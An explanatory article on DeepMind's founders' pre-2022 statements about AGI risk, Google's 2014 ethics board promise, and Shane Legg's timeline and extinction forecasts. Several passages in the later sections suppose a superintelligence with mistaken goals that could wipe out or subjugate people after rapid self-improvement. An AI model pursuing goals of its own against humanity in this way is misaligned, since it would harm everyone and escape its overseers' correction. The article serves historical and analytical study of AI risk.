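# What DeepMind's founders said about AGI risk before 2022, and the ethics board Google promised them in 2014

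## Who founded DeepMind, and why did they talk about AGI risk in 2010?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that has belonged to Google since 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, an aim that most researchers in the field then thought hopeless or slightly embarrassing. Legg also believed, and said publicly, that such a machine might wipe out humanity. When Google bought the company, the founders got it to promise a board to oversee the ethics and safety of their work. Google has never published a list of the board's members.

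Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does only one. Around 2011, people often wrote "human-level machine intelligence" for nearly the same thing. The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term AGI, in 1997. A 2023 TIME profile credits Legg with coming up with it independently in 2002 and spreading it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

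Recursive self-improvement connects these ideas. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that does it better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion"; futurists call it the Singularity. If the loop ran quickly, the first AGI might become a superintelligence before anybody could correct any harmful goals it had picked up. In 2010, people could only guess whether the loop would run quickly, or at all. Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a long article for the magazine *1843*, that the whole idea rested on "a scaffolding of untested presumptions".

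### The three founders

Legg was the first of the founders to become concerned about AGI risk, and his route to it was the most academic. He is a New Zealander who trained in mathematics and was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He used the book to make his own forecast for human-level AI, and took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland.

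Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics. It centres on AIXI, an idealised agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined by combining a general theory of prediction with a theory of how to choose actions. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. But Legg could still prove things about it, and he used the theory behind it to define a measure of intelligence that applies to any machine. In the last chapter, he turned from mathematics to the question of whether building intelligent machines was a good idea.

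Legg's argument there is roughly that the brain is a physical machine with limits, so human intelligence is very unlikely to be the ceiling. The brain weighs about 1.4 kg, runs on some 25 watts, and carries signals at up to 75 metres per second, compared with 300 million in a microchip's wires. A more intelligent machine might be built by scaling down a theory like AIXI, simulating a brain, or evolving an intelligence inside a computer. Legg could not say how likely any of these was to work, but he thought it far from obvious that they would all fail. If one did work, somebody would soon build a much larger version, and the intelligence explosion Good described would follow. Because societies work out their ethics slowly, usually after a technology has already caused trouble, Legg argued that they should start thinking about this early, even if the chance of success in the foreseeable future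 is small.

The modesty of this argument is a strength, because a reader can accept it while believing that AGI will probably not arrive for a long time. Legg wrote that such a machine would be a source of enormous power and might bring either "some kind of a nightmare scenario" or an age of prosperity, but he did not explain how the nightmare would come about. He referred readers to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American organisation, and to its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about how to make a powerful AI safe. After the doctorate, according to a speaker's biography in The Lecture List (2009), Legg won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. These connections mattered two years later, when he and Hassabis needed money.

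Hassabis became interested in AGI through games. Born in north London in 1976, he took up chess at four and by thirteen was the second-best player in the world for his age. As a teenager he programmed *Theme Park*, a simulation game that sold millions of copies. After Cambridge he ran his own games studio, Elixir, which closed in 2005. Hodson writes that watching himself improve at chess had made Hassabis wonder whether a computer could also learn from accumulated experience. He decided he needed to understand the brain first and took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he worked on memory and imagination.

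Hassabis's view of the risk is harder to date. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its belief in a "singleton", which here means a single project that reaches AGI without rivals and so has no need to hurry. *Book review*, a review of the biography on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Hassabis imagines elite scientists working on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre, something like the wartime atomic bomb project in New Mexico. For someone who thinks this way, fear of AGI is a reason to build it, as long as he is in charge and everyone else stays out. This belief is convenient for a founder, but he may still hold it sincerely.

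Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, had no background in the science. TIME describes him as a progressive activist. He had dropped out of Oxford, helped set up a counselling helpline for young British Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. He and Hassabis had long shared an interest in applying computers to society. Hodson reports that even in their schooldays, Hassabis told him the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. According to the LessWrong reviewer's reading of Mallaby, Suleyman was also the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

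### From a London laboratory to Peter Thiel's money

Legg and Hassabis met in 2009 at UCL, where Legg had taken a postdoctoral post. By 2010 both were at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit and were arguing in public that AGI research should draw on the brain. Legg gave a seminar in Oxford that March, and the abstract in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010) advertised "useful design insights for artificial general intelligence". In August Hassabis said in an interview with The Kurzweil Library, *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), that it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint".

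Two days after that interview appeared, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected AGI and wanted to discuss its effects. He said researchers had taken two approaches. Some had tried to write down all the rules of thought by hand, but the brain's workings had proved too subtle for that. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works. (He had told the Kurzweil Library that this second approach was at least fifty years from AGI.) He proposed a middle approach of copying the brain's general methods of learning, such as replaying experiences during sleep to generalize from them. The name DeepMind appeared on a blue swirl in the corner of his opening slide. According to Hodson, this was the first public reference to the company.

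The talk was partly a way to meet Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley billionaire who funded the conference. Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. *Book Review*, another review of Mallaby's biography, published in the Substack newsletter Millicosm, reports that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, an article for *The Spectator*, also credits Yudkowsky with a part in the introduction. Mallaby, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, said that Hassabis kept quiet about the company at first and talked to Thiel, a strong chess player, about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him to his house for the next day, and Hassabis pitched the company there.

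Hodson reports that Thiel put in £1.4m of the £2m that DeepMind raised. Mallaby reports that Thiel paid $2m for half of the company, which is about the same sum at the 2010 exchange rate. Mallaby called the price derisory and said Hassabis had no plan B, since nobody else was willing to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian. The LessWrong reviewer reports that by late 2012 Thiel had decided that further rounds were too expensive and the field too mainstream, and the resulting shortage of money helped push the company towards a sale.

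Part of the reason the founders talked about risk while raising money to build AGI is that in 2010 hardly anybody treated AGI as a practical project except the people who also argued about whether it would kill everyone. Legg had found his readers, and eventually his investor, among them. But the founders didn't have to sound alarmed to get funded. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel had said that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear and that he worried the Singularity would take too long to come. Hassabis's and Legg's talks at the 2010 Summit were not about risk either. Hassabis explained how to build AGI, and *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Legg's talk as "Universal measures of intelligence". The Kurzweil Library's interview with Hassabis also contains nothing about danger. The early warnings on record are Legg's, beginning with his thesis, and they come mostly from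 the years just before and after 2010. The other two founders' private views that summer are known only from later recollection.

### A subject that researchers avoided

In 2008 Legg described superintelligence as "almost taboo" among researchers. He traced this to the 1960s, when leading figures promised that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. When the machines did not arrive, funding agencies cut their budgets, and the remaining researchers learned to avoid the subject. Many stopped using the label "artificial intelligence" for their own work. A young scientist therefore took a professional risk by talking about human-level machines, and a larger one by talking about machines exterminating people.

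Legg told TIME that when he interviewed candidates for DeepMind, he often brought up how soon AGI could arrive and what dangers it might pose, to see how they reacted, "because a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that talking with Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

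Legg recalled this in 2023, when having been early had become flattering, and he did not date the interviews. Still, his thesis supports his account of the general mood, and he wrote it before there was a company to promote. The test also selected, perhaps unintentionally, for people who still wanted the job after hearing that the work might be catastrophic.

### The company from 2010 to 2023

- **15 November 2010.** The official founding date, according to Hodson. The company's first accounts start on 23 September, and it previously had the name Friars 2022 Limited.
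- **January 2014.** Google buys DeepMind, for $600m in Hodson's account and £400m ($658m) in Mallaby's.
- **March 2016.** AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that learned partly by playing against itself, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol in a five-game match in Seoul.
- **2019 to 2022.** Suleyman goes on leave from DeepMind in August 2019, moves to a post at Google soon afterwards, and leaves Google in January 2022.
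- **April 2023.** Google merges DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis runs it, and Legg becomes its chief AGI scientist.

### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence became public in stages, and some of it is more reliable than the rest. The most reliable is what the founders wrote and said at the time under their own names: Legg's thesis, a lecture he gave in London in October 2009, the Summit talks, and interviews from 2010 onwards. All of this was public from the start, though few people read or heard it then.

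For years the public knew of DeepMind's dealings with Google only through leaks. In January 2014 people close to the sale told reporters that Google had agreed to an ethics board. In 2019 Hodson revealed a contract behind that promise, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. He spoke to 25 current and former employees, investors and others, most of whom refused to be named, but his description of the contract rests on one person familiar with the deal. Hassabis turned down several requests for an interview, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. In 2021 unnamed insiders told the press that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for more independence, without success.

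Mallaby's biography, published in March 2026, added names and scenes to much of this. He had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, and according to *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, an announcement by the Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a fellow, he also spoke to rivals, business partners and an "estranged cofounder", presumably Suleyman. The LessWrong reviewer thought most of the book was carefully researched, but noticed that it gets the name of an Oxford institute wrong. The bigger worry is how much the book depends on Hassabis's memory. Unlike Hodson, who had insiders as sources but not Hassabis, Mallaby interviewed him at length. But he did so years after the sale, when Hassabis was still running the company and had an interest in how the story of the board was told.

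## When did Shane Legg expect human-level AI, and how has the forecast fared?

Shane Legg has predicted since about 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in the 2020s. Journalists usually report his forecast as a 50% chance by 2028, and Legg says he has never changed his mind. He has hardly changed the year, but he has changed what he means by it. In 2009 he gave 2028 as the average of all the dates he thought possible. Later he gave even odds of human-level AI by that year. Since 2025 he has used the date for what he calls "minimal AGI", which he expects some years before a machine that can match the best human minds.

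| When | What Legg forecast | What 2028 stood for |
|---|---|---|
| About 1999 to 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI in 2025 | Nothing yet |
| December 2009 | Likeliest year 2025, average 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 | Mean |
| 2011, LessWrong interview | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Median |
| 31 December 2011 | Log-normal curve, likeliest year 2025, average 2028 | Mean |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | Median |
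| December 2025 | 50% for minimal AGI by 2028, full AGI three to six years later | Median, for minimal AGI |
| November 2026 | Reportedly 65% by 2028 | A year by which AGI is more likely than not |

### Where the date came from

Legg's forecast grew out of his reading of Kurzweil, and he dated it to about 2001 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023). His blog suggests a slightly earlier start, because he wrote in December 2009 that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. More importantly, TIME reports that as a young engineer he predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, whereas according to his blog he first predicted 2025 and arrived at 2028 only when he redid the calculation in 2009.

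Legg told Patel he had taken from Kurzweil the claims that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. If both were true, an algorithm that could use more computing and data would become more valuable every year, so people would look harder for one. Finding one would in turn make the computers and data more valuable and draw in more money. Legg thought that sometime in the 2020s it would be possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually make AGI possible.

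This describes very well how large language models came about, but it dates from 2023, when they already existed. It only partly overlaps with the reasons Legg wrote down in 2009, which don't include the growth of data.

### Computing power, algorithms and the brain

Legg gave his reasons in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December 2009, when he was working among neuroscientists at UCL. He began with a graph of the speed of the fastest supercomputers over the previous fifty years, measured in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). He expected the trend to reach about 10^18 by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, which he called "just plain nuts". The 2020 forecast was nearly right. Japan's Fugaku reached a little under half of 10^18 that year, and the American machine Frontier passed the mark in 2022.

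He also noticed that a desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already do about 10^13 operations per second, and that researchers had used weaker cards to train large neural networks about a hundred times faster. Graphics cards turned out to matter more than the supercomputers, because AI laboratories went on to train their models on chips of this kind.

Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. The main question was whether anybody could find the right algorithms. He thought faster computers would help with that too, by speeding up the search and by making inefficient algorithms good enough.

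Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms, and thought it resembled "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It had a system for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards which actions to repeat, and neuroscientists told him they had a good idea of how this worked. The hard part was the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which builds abstract models of the world. Legg doubted that neuroscience would explain the cortex soon enough to be useful, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers would build sequence models good enough to do its job in an AGI.

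I think this is the best prediction in the post, even though none of the techniques he listed was quite the right one. By 2019, neural networks trained to predict the next word were writing passable paragraphs. Legg later told Patel that a very good sequence predictor solves much of the problem of general intelligence, and that his thesis had implied this.

The weakest part of the post was Legg's confidence. He put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. In the first comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman objected that other people with similar knowledge would not give such tightly clustered dates, so Legg needed to explain why they disagreed with him. Legg replied that very few people followed all three of theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing. He said the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, but admitted that his sample might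 be biased.

Shulman then named someone who knew both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly, the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. That is a revealing reply from a man about to found an AGI company, but it doesn't answer the objection. He added that cognitive science seemed shaky to him, "almost like philosophy", though he conceded he hadn't read a lot of it. Shulman had the better argument, regardless of when AGI arrives, because dismissing an expert's field is a poor reason to be 90% confident in an eighteen-year window.

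### Mean, median and mode

Legg's forecast spreads probability over future years. The mode is the single most likely year, the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and the mean is the average of all possible years, weighted by probability. Although all three coincide on a symmetrical bell curve, Legg's curve has a long tail of late dates that makes the mean later, because AGI could not arrive before he made the forecast but might arrive very late. He noticed this in 2009, when his most likely year was still 2025 but the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the mean to 2028.

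On 31 December 2011, in a post that Patel later read back to him, Legg wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. He assumed that nothing "crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war. Log-normal means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve, with a centre μ and a spread σ. Those two numbers fix everything else:

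- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Legg's mode is 14 years after 2011, and his mean is 17 years after. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ and leaves e^(3σ²/2) = 17/14, so σ² = (2/3) × ln(17/14) ≈ 0.129 and σ ≈ 0.36. Then μ = ln 14 + 0.129 ≈ 2.77, and the median is e^2.77, or about 16 years, which falls in roughly 2027. The 10% and 90% points lie 1.28σ either side of μ, at e^(2.77 − 0.46) ≈ 10 years and e^(2.77 + 0.46) ≈ 25 years. On this curve, Legg gave AGI a 10% chance by 2021 and a 90% chance by 2036.

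In an interview for LessWrong the same year, he gave quite different odds. Asked by what year he would give human-level machine intelligence a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming no global catastrophe, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. Those dates are 7, 17 and 39 years after 2011. Each interval is about 2.3 or 2.4 times the one before, so they fit a log-normal curve almost perfectly, but with a σ of about 0.67, nearly double that of the other curve. This wider curve has a mode of about 2022 and a mean of about 2032. In the same interview, he put the risk of extinction soon after human-level machine intelligence at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

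Legg's two forecasts are close in the middle but differ widely in the tails. In the interview, he gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2018 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. On the blog's curve, those chances are about 1% and less than 1%. Both forecasts exclude catastrophes such as war, so these can't explain the difference. More likely, he had a strong feeling about the late 2020s and a much weaker one about the tails, and his answers about the tails depended on how the question was put. I'd trust the interview more, because its question made him think about the tails directly and because its wider spread partly answers Shulman's objection.

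Later accounts conflate these forecasts. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) traces the 50-50 chance by 2028 to Legg's blog in 2011, but the 50% comes from the interview, and the blog gave a mean. Legg himself said in 2025 that anyone could find the 50-50 forecast on his blog from 2009, where 2028 was also an average. The confusion matters little for the headline date, since the blog's 2011 curve gives about a 57% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. But it leaves readers thinking that he has held one precise opinion for a quarter of a century.

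By keeping his forecast at 50% by 2028, Legg has in effect been raising his estimate of how fast the field is moving. Without new evidence, each year that passed without AGI would have lowered the odds of its arriving by then. The blog's curve puts about 43% of its probability before the end of 2026 and another 14% in 2027 and 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, its chance of arriving in the next two years is 14 out of the remaining 57, or about one in four. On the interview's wider curve, it is about one in eight. Legg's unchanged forecast may be a fair response to the progress since 2011 or loyalty to a number that made him famous, and I don't see how anyone else could tell which.

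### The proto-AGI and the games

Legg also made predictions that should have been easier to check. In the post of 31 December 2011, he expected to see "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, language and control of movement, nearly all learned rather than programmed, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

Legg's prediction had not come true by its deadline, the end of 2019. By then AI had learned versions of each ability, but only in separate systems. The nearest match came in 2022, when DeepMind published Gato, a single neural network that could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato could not hear, and it learned mostly by imitating recorded examples, so it was not much good at problems unlike the ones it had seen. I'd call the prediction mostly right,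 but two to three years early. Some forum readers who went back to it thought somebody could have built such a system in 2019 with enough effort. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the prediction correct, because Legg had said the system would exist.

LessWrong also asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. He said the question was difficult, and suggested a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from visual input and transfer its understanding from one game to another. By 2015 DeepMind had a program that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen, but it started from scratch on each one. Gato played many games with one network, but it learned them from demonstrations. Neither program transferred much understanding between games, which was the harder part of the milestone.

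The field then bypassed the milestone, and the systems that persuaded other researchers to take Legg's date seriously had learned from text. His date has held up better than his account of how the field would reach human-level AI. TIME reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, once thought his forecast crazy, but in 2023 both changed their own estimates to between five and twenty years.

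### Minimal AGI, and whether the target has softened

In 2009 and 2011 Legg forecast "roughly human level" AGI without defining the phrase precisely. He told LessWrong that it was rather vague, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. In 2023 he defined AGI to Patel as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and possibly more, and repeated that there was a 50% chance of it by 2028. He added that he would not be surprised if it took longer, and that he could imagine being told in 2029 that he had been wrong and replying that he had only said 50%.

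Two years later, he distinguished between minimal AGI, full AGI and artificial superintelligence in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), released that December. He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent able to do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including feats few people manage, such as inventing a new theory in physics or writing a great symphony. He placed artificial superintelligence somewhere beyond that but admitted he had never found a good definition of it. He kept his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 for minimal AGI and expected full AGI three to six years later.

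I don't think the record since 2023 shows that Legg changed his definition of AGI to preserve his forecast date. He added the word "minimal" to the term, but his definition of minimal AGI is nearly word for word the definition of AGI he gave Patel.

His test for minimal AGI is also strict. A machine would first have to match typical human performance on every one of perhaps thousands of tasks. A team of people, free to look inside the system, would then spend a month or two searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't. If they found one, the machine would fail. Legg said that the AI of late 2025 would not pass because it was poor at learning new skills over time, as a person does in a new job, and unreliable at reasoning about images. For example, it might not work out which of two cars at different distances was bigger.

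The argument that Legg has softened his forecast is stronger if one starts from 2011. Some readers of "human-level machine intelligence" surely imagined a machine that could do whatever any human could, including develop itself further. If Legg meant that too, he has pushed it back to between 2031 and 2034. He has also lowered his claims about what would happen when AGI arrives, saying on the podcast that minimal AGI wouldn't necessarily revolutionise the world, since the typical person isn't an Einstein either.

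He had gone further in March 2024. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that he told an audience at the SXSW festival that AGI might come soon but that its practical deployment was "decades away", because the cost had to fall and robotics had to mature. That is hard to reconcile with the podcast less than two years later, where he thought a job needing 100 software engineers might need only 20 within a few years. Perhaps he was thinking of robots at the festival. Anyone planning around his date for AGI would need to know which kind of AGI he meant and how long afterwards he expected its effects.

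In 2023 Legg's main example of what language models lacked was episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and retain it. He saw no big obstacles to fixing this, but in December 2025 he still listed continual learning as a weakness and still suggested a store of episodic memories as a solution. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis named continual learning and memory as unsolved problems in April 2026. Under a test that a machine fails if it has a single ordinary weakness, this one alone could delay minimal AGI.

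### What has changed in 2026

In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026). Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had been saying that AGI had already been achieved, but Legg thought it premature to declare this, even though he had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. His position counts in his favour, since accepting the executives' claims would have made his forecast look correct.

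Legg revised his forecast on 25 November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he brought his timeline forward, and Inc. Russia gives the new figure as 65% by 2028, up from 50%, though it refers to "AGI" rather than "minimal AGI". Both report the change alongside major research claims from the same fortnight. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and proof-checking software has confirmed it. A physicist using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then proposed a quantum theory of gravity, which other physicists still dispute.

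If those results are what moved him, they are odd evidence for the claim. Helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis is an extraordinary feat of thought, so it belongs with full AGI on Legg's own definitions. Minimal AGI requires a machine with no gaps in ordinary abilities, and a proof about prime numbers has little to do with whether it can learn a new job. The results do cast doubt on the order he described in 2025, with typical abilities first and exceptional ones three to six years later, because some of the exceptional ones seem to have come early. Still, a machine that can do mathematics at this level might help researchers close the remaining gaps, which would be a decent reason to go from 50% to 65%.

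Hassabis's forecasts have moved earlier, toward Legg's. According to Tom's Guide, he gave five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October. He also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so his dates may be partly advocacy. He and Legg run the same laboratory and see the same unreleased work, so their forecasts are hardly independent.

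Other forecasters often predict a different milestone, so their dates are hard to compare with Legg's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code. A machine could meet that standard and still fail Legg's test on the two cars. Their timelines got slightly shorter in August 2026.

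Legg's forecast looks very good next to those of experts at the time. Around when he wrote his blog posts, a survey of 26 less partisan experts, all contributors to a volume on converging technologies backed by the US National Science Foundation, gave a median date of 2085 for an AI functionally equivalent to the human brain. The more recent record also favours people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

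Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts of rapid AI progress rest on the wrong evidence. He says benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter stretches of real research than the benchmarks imply. He also thinks the gap is widening. This bears directly on Legg's forecast, because ordinary weaknesses show up in messy work. But it doesn't settle the matter, since most people couldn't do OpenAI's research either, and minimal AGI only has to match what people typically do.

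Legg's simplest forecast, human-level AGI in 2025, has already failed by his own reckoning. His 50% forecast can't fail in the same way, because a single outcome gives little evidence about whether 50% was the right probability. A miss would count slightly more against a 65% forecast. If a machine were finished in the last weeks of 2028, the result wouldn't be known until 2029, when the second half of his test would end.

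## How likely did Shane Legg think human extinction was?

In 2011 Shane Legg guessed that badly made AI had a "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of wiping out humanity within about a year of reaching human level. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Online lists now wrongly present the range as his overall probability of doom. Journalists more often quoted another sentence from the same answer, in which he said he expected humans to go extinct eventually, but they usually left out his point that this might take a million years.

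### Before DeepMind

Legg wrote about this worry before he put a number on it. The ending of his thesis, which he called "more speculative" in the abstract for his June 2008 defence, is mostly about power. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a superintelligent machine would be powerful by definition. On the last page, he quoted Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but found it perhaps too pessimistic about human nature. He wrote instead that "power amplifies intention".

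Legg didn't say whose intention he meant. It could be that of a tyrant who owns an obedient superintelligence, or that of a superintelligence with mistaken goals of its own, and he put no probability on either danger. Supervising the owners might prevent the first, but it would do little about the second if nobody knew how to give a machine the right goals.

Legg was more specific on Halloween 2009, when he spoke to about 50 people at a meeting of the futurist group UKH+ at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) described the talk on his blog two days later, in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Most of the talk was technical. Legg spent about 100 minutes on the first 30 slides, which included a program called MC-AIXI, a cut-down version of the ideal agent in his thesis. It had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple Pac-Man without anyone programming in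 good strategies. He then turned to the brain's reward-learning system, parts of which researchers could by then switch on and off in genetically modified mice.

The last of his 43 slides was "the Halloween Scenario". It made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or 10^15 operations per second, are widely available.
- AI researchers have powerful algorithms that explain and reproduce deep belief networks, a type of many-layered neural network.
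- Neuroscientists understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs, and that some would get promising results and be allowed to use supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops of the day. But he thought there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

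Wood explained that this was a nightmare because, if somebody moved an almost human-level program from a desktop to a supercomputer, a superintelligence might suddenly emerge, with unpredictable results. That sudden emergence is the weakest part of the scenario, because running a thousand times faster would let a program do nearly three years' work in a day but wouldn't necessarily give it an ability it lacked.

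No superintelligence appeared in the early 2020s, and only parts of the scenario came true. Home graphics cards approached a petaflop by 2022, but only in low-precision arithmetic that is good enough for neural networks. Deep belief networks went out of fashion, though other deep networks took over the field. Companies got much further without a detailed understanding of the brain than Legg expected. But he was right that many groups would pursue AGI on enormous computers without a practical theory of how to make it safe.

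Wood saw only two possible responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which would be very hard because they worked independently in many countries. The other was to look for reasons to think AGI would take longer, which he called reckless given the progress Legg had described.

### The 2011 interview

Legg gave his estimate to Alexander Kruel, who was emailing AI experts a list of questions about risk and posting the replies on LessWrong. In his template letter, preserved in *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel said that he was not a journalist and that this was "an informal interview for a community blog". DeepMind was then about a year old. Legg's answers are short and conversational, and he probably didn't expect newspapers to keep quoting them for years.

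Kruel asked Legg how likely "badly done AI" was to have negative consequences, meaning human extinction, or extremely negative ones, meaning that humans suffer. Legg replied that it depended on the definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He said he didn't know how likely extinction within that first year was: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

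Legg took suffering to mean prolonged suffering, and thought it quite unlikely. He said a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently", and he didn't think anybody would deliberately design one to maximise human suffering. This is his weakest answer, because efficiency would prevent prolonged suffering only if the machine were trying to get rid of people. A machine that kept people alive for some purpose of its own, or a government that used one to run its prisons, could cause a great deal of suffering without anybody setting out to maximise it.

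Kruel also asked how likely it was that a human-level AGI would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no figures. He suspected that the people who understood the system would scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would probably start improving itself only after that. He said progress from there "could be very fast, could be impossible", the latter because even the best possible algorithms might gain little from additional computing power.

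This fits what he had written and said before. In the thesis, somebody builds a much larger machine after the first success, and in the Halloween scenario, somebody gives a promising project time on a supercomputer. In each case the dangerous step is a human decision, so other people could in principle prevent it, as long as someone is in a position to refuse. That makes these scenarios more hopeful than one in which a program escapes its makers overnight.

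Kruel asked Legg how AI compared with other existential risks, and which risk most threatened Legg's personal long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce it. Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted that he knew little about pathogens. His answer ranks the two risks but doesn't show how large he thought either was.

Legg thought the world should spend much more on AI risk, but that money alone wouldn't help much and might make things worse. He saw the main obstacle as cultural, and expected the serious study of AGI risk to stay on the fringe until people believed that human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes.

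But Legg also feared what would happen once mainstream researchers began to worry. By then, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He didn't suggest how to draw enough attention to the risk that people would prepare for it, without prompting the most powerful of them to hurry. Google bought DeepMind less than three years later.

### What "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" measures

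Kruel wrote his question as a conditional probability: the chance of extinction given badly done AI. To get from there to an overall figure, let E be extinction within a year of human-level AI and B be the event that its builders do it badly. Then

P(E) = P(B) × P(E given B) + P(not B) × P(E given not B)

Legg's range is for P(E given B), the chance of human extinction if AI is built badly. He gave no figure for P(B), the chance that the builders get it wrong. If well-made AI never causes extinction, the overall chance of extinction is 2.5% to 25% when P(B) is 50%, and 0.5% to 5% when P(B) is 10%.

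Legg's overall estimate therefore depends heavily on what "badly done" means. It could mean careless work that a competent team would avoid, in which case his estimate may have been quite low. Or it could mean any AI built without a sound theory of how to make it safe. He had said in 2009 that no such theory would exist by the early 2020s, so on that reading almost any AI would count as badly done, and his overall estimate would be close to the full 5% to 50%. His answer doesn't settle which he meant. He mentioned only "something like human level AI" and didn't repeat "badly done", so he may have been thinking of human-level AI in general.

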